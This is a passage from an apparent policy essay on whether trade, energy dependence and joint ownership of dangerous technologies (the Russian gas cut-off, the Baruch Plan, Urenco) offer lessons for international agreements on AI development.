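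Solomon Polachek and Jun Xiang reached the opposite conclusion in "How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War in an Incomplete Information Game" (2010). A would lose its trade too if B rejected the offer, so A has a reason not to bargain too hard. The results below show how much this matters in the $100 example if A makes whatever offer gives it the most money on average.

| Value of the trade that war would end | A's offer to B | Chance of war |
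|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 25% |
| $5 to each country | $40 | 12.5% |
| $10 to each country | $40 | 0% |
| $10 to B, nothing to A | $35 | 12.5% |

Opportunity cost can therefore prevent war in this kind of model, and it works best when both sides have something to lose. When only B benefits from the trade, the risk of war falls half as much and B gets a worse settlement. A country that depends on a rival's AI industry would be in B's position if the rival didn't depend on it in return.

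Gartzke and colleagues think that economic ties help mainly by giving governments a way to prove they are serious without using force. Suppose countries A and B are in a dispute, and B can end their trade before A offers a settlement. If B dreads war, it will keep the trade, because it expects to accept a poor settlement in the end. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway, so it gives up less by ending it early. Ending the trade therefore shows A that B is determined, and A can make a better offer. Without any trade to cut off, B might have had to use force to show its determination.

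One of their examples is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when Germany demanded compensation for France's advance into Morocco. France and Britain began withdrawing money from German banks, and the resulting financial crisis threatened Germany's ability to exchange its currency for gold. Germany gave way in November. The withdrawals were a fairly convincing sign of French and British resolve because they also endangered the international gold standard, which both countries valued.

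Another example is the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped its attack on Egypt. Britain ordered a ceasefire within a day or so. But this looks more like pressure than signalling, because the cost fell mainly on Britain. The United States could apply this pressure because Britain depended on it much more than it depended on Britain.

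Dafoe and Kelsey (2014), in *Observing the capitalist peace*, looked for signalling in six cases where it should have been easiest to find. They used media reports and government documents to check whether the people involved treated market losses as evidence of resolve. They concluded that such signalling may happen in major conflicts but probably does not explain much of the link between open capital markets and peace.

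Fearon's account includes another cause of war that may matter more for AI. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise that it will not exploit its strength later, so a weaker rival may prefer to fight now. A government that expected its opponent to gain a decisive lead in AI would face this problem. Signalling would not solve it, because showing how determined a country is today does not reassure its rival about what it will do later.

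### What the statistics show

Most statistical studies compare pairs of countries year by year. They count *militarised disputes*, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another. This category is very broad. *Causes of Peace* (Oneal and Russett, 2001) notes that one standard dataset counts Peru's seizures of American fishing boats as uses of force.

Oneal and Russett studied nearly 10,000 pairs of countries between 1885 and 1992. For each pair, they divided the trade between the two countries by each country's national income and used the lower figure, because the less dependent country has less reason to avoid conflict. They then compared a pair whose figure was near the bottom of the range for neighbouring countries with a pair near the top. The annual risk of a dispute with at least one military death was 0.86% for the pair that traded less and 0.58% for the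 pair that traded more, a difference of 32%. The risk of any militarised dispute was 20% lower for the pair that traded more. A similar increase in democracy reduced the risk of a fatal dispute by 86%, so trade seems to help, but much less than democracy does.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Low to moderate trade dependence made disputes less likely, but extensive dependence made them more likely, whether or not it was mutual. Barbieri found no effect of trade on whether countries went to war, but the data included only 14 wars, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

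Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Barbieri compares trade with one partner to a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett compare it to national income. A poor country that trades very little, but mostly with one neighbour, looks highly dependent on that neighbour under Barbieri's measure and hardly dependent under theirs. National income is probably the better basis for measuring opportunity cost, since it shows how much of the economy a war would put at risk. Oneal and Russett (1999) re-examined the question in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, using data for 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduced conflict.

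Fewer studies look at investment than at trade. Using data from 1951 to 1985, Gartzke and colleagues examined pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. They measured direct investment relative to national income and used an index of how few restrictions a government placed on payments and capital movements. When both measures rose by one standard deviation, the estimated annual risk of a dispute between neighbours fell from 1.05% to 0.28%. This is a bigger effect than most studies find for trade. But investment data were so scarce that the full analysis had only 2,133 observations, about a tenth as many as their basic model.

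The study's measures also describe each country's openness to capital from anywhere, not how much the two countries had invested in each other. The result suggests that countries open to world finance fight less, but it does not show that France would be less likely to attack a country in which it owned factories. A mutual stake in AI is much more like France owning those factories, so these data cannot test its effect. Pairs in which one country fixed its currency to the other's, the study's closest measure of a one-sided financial tie, had more disputes, although colonial history may explain this.

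Erik Gartzke took the argument further in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007), which covers the decades after the Second World War. He found fewer disputes among countries that were economically developed, financially open or similar in their foreign-policy interests. Once he accounted for these factors, democracy no longer seemed to make disputes less likely. Allan Dafoe corrected problems in the statistical model in "Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace" (2011) and showed that democracy did have an effect. His correction does not settle whether financial openness also makes disputes less likely.

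### Whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade

All these studies face the problem that friendly countries trade with and invest in each other, while investors avoid places where they expect war. Trade and peace would therefore be correlated even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict. Oneal and Russett found clear evidence that conflict reduces trade. A fatal dispute lowered trade between two countries by about a third the next year and by about a quarter the year after.

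To separate the two effects, they tested whether past trade helped to predict disputes after accounting for up to seven years of earlier disputes. It did, and the reductions of 32% and 20% come from this test. But the test cannot rule out that companies leave a country because they expect a war, in which case trade would fall before the fighting starts without causing it.

When Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker (1998) accounted for the number of years since two countries' last dispute, the link between trade and peace disappeared. Oneal and Russett replied that a long peace may itself be a result of trade, so this method can hide a real effect. Two later studies jointly estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other, and found only that conflict affected trade. Hegre, Oneal and Russett re-analysed the data from both studies in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). Large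 countries and close neighbours trade more and also fight more, but one study had left out distance and the other had not fully accounted for size. When Hegre and colleagues accounted for both factors, trade again reduced conflict.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the growth of air freight between 1962 and 2014 as a natural experiment. Cheaper flights helped some pairs of countries much more than others because of geography. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, according to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the same economists co-wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight made little difference to them. If trade prevents conflict, disputes should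 have become rarer between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq.

Economists found that a doubling of trade reduced the probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30%. They got a similar result when they studied the Soviet Union's decision in 1985 to open its airspace, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. This makes it hard to argue that peace caused all of the trade. However, planes also carry tourists, students, migrants and diplomats, who may account for some of the effect.

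More trade also made governments less likely to see each other as threatening rivals, according to CSIS. In the race model, enmity is one of the main causes of danger. If trade makes governments less hostile in general, it could reduce the pressure to race even if nobody owns a share in a foreign lab.

These are averages, and the effect may vary a lot between countries. A study by Lee and Pyun of 243,225 observations from 1950 to 2000, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), found that trade between two countries did most for peace when they shared a border. The United States does not border China or any Gulf state. Ito's *Trade and War, Revisited* found that trade reduced disputes between democracies, but had little or no effect when one country was authoritarian. If that holds, trade would do little to reduce disputes over AI with China, Saudi Arabia, Qatar or the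 UAE, which are all authoritarian. But the air-freight study found some of its largest effects in China and Myanmar, so the question is still open.

### The outbreak of war in 1914

Duck of Minerva's *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) cites World War I as a counterexample to the claim that trade causes peace. In the usual account, people thought a major war was impossible because Europe's economies were so closely linked.

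Norman Angell, a British journalist, is the writer most associated with this belief. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he argued that modern wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which an invading army cannot carry home. If German soldiers looted the Bank of England, the panic would spread to German banks that did business in London, and German merchants would lose more than the army had gained. Angell concluded that war would not pay, even for the winner, but he feared that governments might fight anyway and campaigned to convince them. The First World War supported his view of the costs, but that view had little influence on the decisions to fight.

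The main powers had close commercial ties. Britain was Germany's largest export market, London banks financed much of Germany's trade, and British insurers covered many German merchant ships. But their long-term investment mostly went elsewhere. Herbert Feis's *Europe, the World's Banker* (1930) shows that only about 6% of Britain's foreign investment was in Europe, and about a quarter of France's was in Russia, its ally. Britain, France and Germany each had much more to lose from the end of trade than from the loss of property in enemy countries.

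So 1914 is a poor test of whether mutual investment prevents war, though it is a fairly good test of whether trade does. Investment then also followed a similar pattern to AI investment in 2026, when most of the foreign money in American labs comes from friendly countries. French loans to Russia strengthened an alliance but gave France no stake in Germany's prosperity. Emirati investment in American labs could likewise bring the United States and the UAE closer without making either more cautious towards China.

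Historians still disagree about who was most responsible for the war. Fritz Fischer emphasised Germany's ambitions, while Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), described a crisis that leaders in several capitals made worse. Most accounts give far more weight to alliances, military plans and the fear of falling behind than to trade. German generals worried that Russia was rearming and would be too strong to defeat by about 1917. This is the problem Fearon described, in which a rival's promises are hard to believe because it will be stronger later, and Germany's trade with Britain did not solve it.

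In "Trading on Preconceptions" (2012), Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the argument that economic ties make war less likely, despite the First World War. They point out that the war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, that Russia soon intervened, and that these three countries had weaker economic ties than the Western powers did. The more closely linked powers had settled several earlier crises peacefully and then joined the war because of their alliances. This defence is reasonable, but it shows how easily a conflict that starts elsewhere can overcome the effect of economic ties. A confrontation over Taiwan could likewise overcome the effect of any AI investments between the United States and China.

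Financial signalling also failed in 1914. Niall Ferguson found from bond prices that investors hardly reacted to the danger until the last week or so of July, after Austria-Hungary had sent its ultimatum to Serbia. Germany had also learned from Agadir, and its central bank had been building up its gold reserves since 1911. A government that has suffered from financial pressure will try to become less vulnerable, so the same signal may be weaker the next time.

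### Expectations about future trade

Dale Copeland argues that governments care less about their current trade than about the trade they expect in the future. He developed this theory in a 1996 article and in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). If a dependent country expects trade to continue, it has a strong reason to keep the peace. If it expects its partner to cut it off, it has little to lose from war and may want to seize markets or raw materials before it becomes weaker. The same level of dependence can therefore make war either less or more likely.

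Japan in 1941 is the clearest case. It imported most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer in response to Japan's expansion in Asia. Japan's leaders knew their reserves would run down and decided to attack while they still could. Copeland also thinks Germany's fear of losing access to foreign markets and raw materials contributed to the First World War, though historians dispute how much this mattered.

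Copeland's theory predicts that falling trade is more dangerous than steady or rising trade. Oneal and Russett tested this by assuming that governments expect recent trends to continue. They compared three pairs of countries that ended up with the same level of trade. The annual risk of a fatal dispute was 0.58% if trade had been steady for seven years, 0.61% if it had risen from nothing and 0.55% if it had fallen by half. The risk was lowest where trade had fallen, which counts slightly against the theory.

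However, the test is weak. The pair with falling trade had traded more over the full seven years, which might explain its lower risk. Recent trends are also a poor guide to expectations when a government can cut off supplies overnight. Japan had little reason to expect the embargo from its past oil imports, and Anthropic's foreign customers had no reason to expect the American order of June 2026 from their past use of its models.

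If Copeland is right, the size of a foreign stake in AI matters less than whether its owner expects to keep the benefits. Abu Dhabi's data centres need American chips, so their value depends on whether Washington keeps approving sales. China has already lost access to many advanced chips and has good reason to expect more restrictions, so an offer of shares in American labs would probably do little to restrain it. CSIS cites Europe's reliance on Russian gas before 2022 as a recent example of a profitable tie becoming a vulnerability.

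### From fewer disputes to a safety agreement

None of these studies measures whether governments agree to limit a technology. Two countries can avoid a militarised dispute by leaving each other alone, but a safety agreement requires them to negotiate, accept inspections and give up something valuable. Using the evidence on trade to make a prediction about AI treaties would therefore require several further assumptions.

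For cross-border investment in AI labs to make conflict less likely, small shareholdings would have to affect governments as trade does, and trade supports jobs and businesses across an economy. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic is large for an investment firm, but few people in the UAE would notice if it disappeared. The countries most likely to come into conflict would also need to hold stakes in each other's labs, which the United States and China hardly do.

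Better relations would then have to lead to limits on AI. This is plausible, since governments that see each other as less threatening have less reason to race and may find each other's promises easier to believe. But they may also see less need for a treaty.

Finally, the agreement must not destroy the investment that encouraged the two countries to cooperate. A cap on compute might wipe out the value of shares in a frontier lab, but it would not hurt a company that sells clothes or cars abroad. Trade in other goods may therefore be a better foundation for an AI agreement than investment in AI, because it gives both countries a reason to stay on good terms but no reason to oppose limits on AI.

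Fewer studies examine treaties directly. Peter Egger, Christoph Jeßberger and Mario Larch (2011) found that countries that opened up to trade and investment tended to join more international environmental agreements. Oneal and Russett found that countries in many of the same international organisations also traded more with each other, though many of these organisations exist to promote trade. Both results fit the idea that economic ties encourage cooperation. But many environmental agreements require little of their members, so joining one is more like signing a declaration on AI than accepting a cap on compute.

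The closest comparison is Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007), which examines nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East that considered or pursued nuclear weapons. Solingen argues that leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment for growth, as in South Korea and Taiwan, were more willing to forgo nuclear weapons than leaders who kept their economies closed, as in North Korea. This is evidence that economic ties can help restrain a dangerous technology, although South Korea and Taiwan also depended on American protection. A nuclear programme would have endangered the factories and electronics businesses that foreigners had invested in, whereas investors in a frontier AI lab have put money into the technology that a safety agreement would restrict.

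## Energy trade: when dependence restrains and when it becomes a weapon

The statistics on trade and war cover every kind of good. Advanced chips differ from most goods because few countries supply them and buyers cannot quickly find another source. Energy is a closer parallel to chips, and governments have used energy trade both to reassure former enemies and to pressure customers.

### Hirschman on trade and power

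Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains how trade can give one country power over another. Both countries gain from trade, so both lose if either government stops it, but one usually loses more. Keohane and Nye later analysed this asymmetric dependence. The country with more to lose tends to give way on political questions, often before anyone has made a threat. Hirschman called this the *influence effect*.

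The influence is stronger if the weaker country gains a lot from the trade, would face a long and painful adjustment without it, and has powerful domestic groups that depend on it for income. Those groups will press their government to stay on good terms with the trading partner. Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany also paid above world prices for the region's crops, so farmers would have earned less by selling elsewhere.

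On this account, trade might reduce the number of disputes partly because the weaker side concedes. Such concessions would not lead to an agreement that constrains the stronger side.

Hirschman later thought he had portrayed the weaker country as too passive. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a dependent country usually cares more about escaping dependence than the dominant country cares about maintaining it. His theory also gave finance little role. Barry Eichengreen notes on interest.co.nz that international financial markets were inactive when Hirschman developed it but have since become a major means of pressure.

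### Coal and steel after the Second World War

The European Coal and Steel Community was meant to stop one country from gaining this kind of power over its neighbours. France feared that West Germany would use its coal and steel to dominate the rest of Europe or rearm. In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed putting both countries' coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, which he said would make war between them "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined the two countries in signing a treaty the next year.

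The High Authority had considerable powers on paper, according to *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007). It could fine companies, prohibit some investments, approve or reject mergers and, in a declared crisis, set production quotas. However, a council of national ministers had to agree to its policy measures. The Community did not own the mines and steelworks, so this was shared control rather than cross-border shareholding.

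Alter and Steinberg conclude that the European Coal and Steel Community was mainly a "paper tiger". France kept controlling steel prices in breach of the treaty, and West Germany stopped breaking up its steel companies. When a glut of coal caused a crisis in 1959, France, West Germany and Italy refused to let the High Authority manage it. The members did not declare a crisis and accept compulsory quotas until 1981, when the steel industry was in trouble.

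France also needed German coal less than it had expected, because cheap American coal became available. Peace held anyway, which is evidence against the idea that mutual dependence preserved it.

The best argument for the European Coal and Steel Community comes from the historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote. He thought its economic effects were slight but credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. Ending that contest gave Germany's neighbours some assurance even when members ignored the rules. Engelsberg Ideas' *America’s role in the creation of Europe’s postwar prosperity* gives more credit to Washington, arguing that American diplomacy found the way out of the Franco-German security problem. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* describes the Community as the product of ordinary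 political bargains, in which France wanted to limit the advantages of German heavy industry.

American troops and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also gave France and West Germany strong reasons not to fight. A single case is not enough to separate these causes. The Community probably helped, but more by reassuring France than by making war expensive.

### The Siberian pipeline dispute of 1982

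West European governments took a more hopeful view of energy dependence than the United States did. In the early 1980s they agreed to help the Soviet Union build a 3,000-mile pipeline that would carry up to 40 billion cubic metres of gas a year from the Urengoi field in Siberia to Western Europe. *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out both sides' reasoning. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would threaten to cut off the gas in a crisis and would spend its earnings on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on Middle Eastern oil, needed the equipment orders during a recession, and thought that trade might stabilise relations with Moscow.

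European companies had large contracts at stake. Mannesmann of West Germany and Creusot-Loire of France had orders for compressor equipment worth $940 million, and Nuovo Pignone of Italy had orders worth $560 million (Dziggel 2016, *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions*). John Brown Engineering in Glasgow was to supply 21 turbines. A group of German banks agreed to lend the Soviet Union $1.13 billion to buy German equipment.

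Washington could interfere because the compressors needed rotors that General Electric had patented. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and General Electric lost $175 million of orders. But Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company, could make the rotors under licence. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that Alsthom was the only European licensee with the facilities to make the rotors, so the ban targeted a real bottleneck.

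The European governments told their companies to deliver. At Dresser France, American ownership counted for little because the factory and its workers were in France. The parent company in Dallas ordered Dresser France to stop work on 21 compressors, but the French government then used a 1959 law to requisition its services, and three compressors left Le Havre in August.

Washington first barred Dresser France and Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods or technology. Within about a week, four senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and the government limited them to oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. In *Reagan letter to Thatcher* (1982), he presented this as part of an agreement to develop alternatives to further Soviet gas contracts, tighten controls on high technology and coordinate credit. Hansard's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* records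 that Margaret Thatcher welcomed the end of what she called heavy penalties on British companies. NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord* reported that François Mitterrand denied France had joined any accord.

Dziggel judges the sanctions a failure because they had almost no effect on the European decision to go ahead. One reason they failed was that the Soviet Union had begun making its own turbines. Another, according to Riddle, a website on Russian politics, was that the United States did not want to bear the costs itself. Reagan had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union while asking Europeans to give up their contracts.

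American officials were also wrong about the short term. Gas from the new pipeline reached Western Europe in 1984, and Moscow did not use it for blackmail in the seven years before the Soviet collapse. The Soviet Union badly needed the foreign currency. West Germany also had what Hardt and Gold called a "safety net" of Dutch, Norwegian and domestic gas, so a cut-off would have achieved little.

### Russian gas, from Nord Stream to the cut-off

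This experience encouraged German governments to hope that trade would make Russia more open and less hostile, an idea known by the slogan *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. Supporters could point out that Moscow had delivered gas through some of the worst years of the Cold War, and that Germany had reunified peacefully. Angela Merkel made a more modest argument in 2022, saying that she had never expected trade to change Vladimir Putin but had thought it sensible to keep some economic ties when political ones were failing.

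The Nord Stream pipeline opened in 2011 and carried Russian gas under the Baltic Sea directly to Germany. A second pipeline, Nord Stream 2, went ahead in 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea. By 2021 Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports. For the whole European Union (EU), the share was 45% before the invasion of Ukraine, according to *End of Russian gas imports to the EU* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW.

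Germany suspended approval of Nord Stream 2 on February 22, 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Putin then demanded payment for gas in roubles, and in April the state-controlled company Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. Gazprom reduced flows through Nord Stream to 40% of capacity in June and 20% in July, blaming a turbine repair and Western sanctions, and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions wrecked most of the pipes a few weeks later.

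At first the cuts may have paid for themselves, because buyers could not quickly use less gas and prices soared. Gazprom reported a record profit of about 2.5 trillion roubles for the first half of 2022. But Europe adjusted, and EU imports of Russian gas fell from more than 167 billion cubic metres in 2021 to 38.5 billion in 2024, according to OSW. Norway became the largest supplier of gas, and the United States the largest supplier of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU approves plan to phase out Russian gas imports by 2028* (2025). Gazprom could not easily redirect its gas, because the pipelines from its main Siberian fields led west. In 2023 it made its first annual loss in more than two decades.

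On January 26, 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a permanent ban on Russian gas imports, according to S&P Global's *EU grants final approval to end Russian gas, LNG imports* (2026). The ban will cover LNG under long-term contracts from January 1, 2027, and the remaining pipeline gas by November 2027.

European companies have kept buying Russian gas ahead of the EU's import ban. Imports were rising in the summer, according to Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026). LNG came in mainly through Spain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and pipeline gas went to Hungary, Slovakia and Greece. Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) reported in December that EU ports expected 17 cargoes from Russia's Yamal LNG plant in November, compared with 10 in October.

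### What the cross-border holdings did

Besides trading gas, Russian and German companies bought into each other's gas industries, which makes their case a better test of financial entanglement than most energy disputes. Wintershall, then part of the chemical company BASF, acquired stakes in Siberian gas fields. In return, Gazprom received shares in German gas trading and storage businesses. In a further swap in 2015, Gazprom took full control of those businesses, including a share of the gas store at Rehden, which was the largest in Germany. German, Dutch and French companies together owned 49% of the first Nord Stream pipeline.

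In principle, each side had given the other a *hostage*, the economic term for an asset that one party places within another's reach to make its promise believable. Germany could seize Gazprom's property if Russia broke its contracts, and Russia could seize Wintershall's if Germany acted against it.

Germany and Russia each eventually took control of energy assets owned by the other's companies. Germany took control of Gazprom's subsidiary, Gazprom Germania, in April 2022 and nationalised it that November. Wintershall announced in January 2023 that it was leaving Russia and that the Russian state had in effect expropriated its joint ventures there. A few months later, Putin put the Russian power stations of Uniper, a German energy company, under state management.

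So the threat of seizure was real, but it did not prevent the war or the cut-off. Gazprom Germania was worth far less to Russia than what Putin wanted in Ukraine. He was also prepared to risk much larger assets, such as the roughly $300 billion of central bank reserves that Western governments froze.

Gazprom's German storage gave it another weapon. In the autumn of 2021 it let its European stores run very low, so Europe entered the crisis with less gas in reserve. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, said in January 2022 that Gazprom's sites had about 10% of EU storage capacity but accounted for half of the shortfall. Germany could have seized Gazprom's German stores earlier, but before the invasion it would have been hard to justify taking over a company that was still fulfilling its long-term contracts.

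The largest losses fell on companies that had no say in the war. Uniper had promised its customers gas at agreed prices and had to buy replacement gas at crisis prices. It lost about €19 billion in 2022, and the German government nationalised it to prevent its collapse. BP, which owned 19.75% of the Russian oil company Rosneft, announced three days after the invasion that it would give up the stake. It took a charge of about $24 billion. The stake had given BP two seats on Rosneft's board but no influence over the Russian government.

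### Whether the stakes delayed the war or the response

The best argument that energy ties delayed war is that Russia once needed Ukraine's pipelines to reach most of its European customers, so a war would have endangered its own sales. Each new pipeline around Ukraine reduced that risk, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion five months after workers finished Nord Stream 2. Ukrainian and Polish officials had warned for years that bypassing Ukraine would make an attack easier.

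But Nord Stream 2 never opened, so Russia still needed Ukraine's pipelines when it invaded. Russian gas kept crossing Ukraine for almost three years of war, until the transit contract expired on January 1, 2025. Russia earned money from the gas and paid Ukraine transit fees. Mutual dependence apparently kept the gas flowing but didn't prevent the invasion. Russia had also annexed Crimea in 2014, when it depended even more on the Ukrainian route.

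There is better evidence that energy ties delayed the response. After 2014, EU sanctions did not cover gas, and Germany let Gazprom acquire more storage and plan another pipeline. In 2022 the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas. Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that an immediate gas embargo would put a great many people out of work. Economists led by Rüdiger Bachmann disagreed, estimating in "What if?" (March 2022) that a complete stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany 0.5% to 3% of national income. Germany had to manage without Nord Stream from September and struggled, especially in energy-intensive industries, but it avoided the collapse Scholz had feared.

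The delay lasted longest where local companies were making money. OSW attributes part of Hungary's and Slovakia's reluctance to profits from reselling surplus Russian gas, which went to Gazprom's partners and to people in the ruling establishment. This fits Hirschman's point about powerful groups at home, and it resembles the capture argument about AI investors. Slovakia agreed to several rounds of sanctions only in return for energy guarantees. The European Commission finally based the gas ban on trade and energy law, which requires a qualified majority instead of unanimity, so that the two countries could not veto it.

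A sceptic could say that the stakes had neither effect and that governments acted on how dangerous they thought Russia was. Poland, the best example, bought around half of its gas from Russia in 2021 but was among the strongest supporters of sanctions. It had spent years preparing to do without that gas by building an LNG terminal and a new pipeline from Norway. Germany had similar warnings but no LNG terminal.

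Poland shows that a dependent country can still respond firmly if it expects trouble and prepares for it. But Poland prepared partly by reducing its dependence, so dependence may still have affected how other countries responded. Energy ties probably did little to delay the war and slowed Europe's response to it.

### When dependence restrains

It matters whether trading partners depend on each other equally, but the balance changes with time. Over a single winter, Europe needed Russian gas more than Russia needed European money. But Russia lost more over several years, because Europe found other suppliers and Gazprom did not find enough other customers. Putin may have expected Europe to give in before it had adjusted. A supplier in that position has a reason to act early, before its customers find alternatives.

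A supplier is less tempted to cut off energy when its customer has substitutes. In the 1980s, West Germany paid to maintain backup arrangements that made a Soviet cut-off unattractive. Germany opened its first LNG terminal in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Having one before the war would have weakened Russia's threat to cut off gas. But when a customer can easily switch, its supplier has less assurance that the trade will continue, so protecting against blackmail also weakens the mutual dependence that was supposed to restrain both sides.

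Who bears the loss also matters. A government that can pass it on to foreign shareholders, consumers or a state company may largely ignore the loss. BP's shareholders lost far more than the Russian officials who started the war. A tie might restrain a leader if losing it would quickly threaten their hold on power, but it would also make them easier to blackmail.

A pipeline joins one seller to one buyer, and both suffer if it closes. Abu Dhabi's dependence on advanced chips is more lopsided, because Nvidia can sell to someone else. But installed chips keep working after an embargo, so a ban on new sales takes effect more slowly than closing a valve and gives the buyer time to develop its own chips. Access to a model over the internet can be cut off quickly, like gas, and Washington did so almost at once in June 2026. A shareholder can withhold only future investment, because the lab already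 has the money. If relations break down, the lab's government has power over the shares, as Moscow had over BP's stake in Rosneft. MGX's holding in Anthropic therefore gives Washington more leverage than it gives Abu Dhabi.

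## Joint ownership of a dangerous technology: uranium plants, satellites and proposals for AI

MGX owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic and its machines remain under American control. One way to correct this kind of imbalance is for several governments to own a risky facility jointly. Each gets some of the output or profit, and staff from each country can see what the others are doing there. Governments have tried this with uranium enrichment and communications satellites, and some researchers now propose it for AI.

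### The plan for an international atomic authority

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world could control atomic energy. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw the work.

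The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but decided that inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps in making reactor fuel are the same as those in making a bomb, so inspectors would have to look for bad intentions behind lawful work. They would need to know as much as the people they were checking, but experts that good would not want such a dreary job. One large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. As long as countries ran these plants themselves, each would suspect its rivals of cheating and be tempted to cheat first.

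The consultants therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would control the world's uranium and thorium and own the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could run safer reactors under licence. Any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal, and an illegal mine is much easier to notice than the misuse of a legal one. The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that no government knew more than the Authority's staff.

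The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". If the scheme collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their territory, no country would gain a great advantage. The consultants also relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that such fuel is not technically possible.

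### Why the Soviet Union refused

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the UN talks, presented a tougher version in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Private companies would keep mining and refining uranium. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until a later stage.

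The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed military secrets, and the United States could then have withdrawn and lost little. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before it had any reliable way to check on the Soviet Union.

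In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. The two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and were soon negotiating mainly for propaganda. Joint ownership was also a problem because Soviet officials expected America's friends to have a majority in any authority, which could then control part of the Soviet economy. They had little use for a share in an organisation where other members would outvote them, especially when their scientists were already working on a bomb.

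### Urenco, and how its designs reached Pakistan

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands tried joint ownership on a smaller scale. All three were developing gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas very fast to separate out the isotope that reactors and bombs need. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which led to the founding of the enrichment company Urenco. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of it, and two German utilities, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third.

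The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the treaty. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government must agree unanimously before Urenco can send technology abroad, export its equipment or choose a site for a major plant. Urenco may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and the three governments may not help any state without nuclear weapons to get them. A member can leave after ten years with a year's notice, but the safeguards and secrecy rules still apply.

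The members also gave up the right to use centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, a rare example of states limiting their own programmes in favour of a joint one. But the treaty did not limit how much uranium they could enrich together, and Urenco even had to do its best to meet every order from customers in the three countries. By the end of 2012 it had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market (Hibbs and Rengifo 2013, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*).

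As a safeguard, Urenco probably helped most by reassuring people about West Germany. According to a 2005 expert report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an enrichment plant on German soil was politically sensitive in the early 1970s. The partners instead built the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, where an international team ran it. This gave West Germany fuel while letting its neighbours see what it was doing. However, Urenco was founded more for commercial reasons than as a safeguard, and West Germany was already an ally that had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

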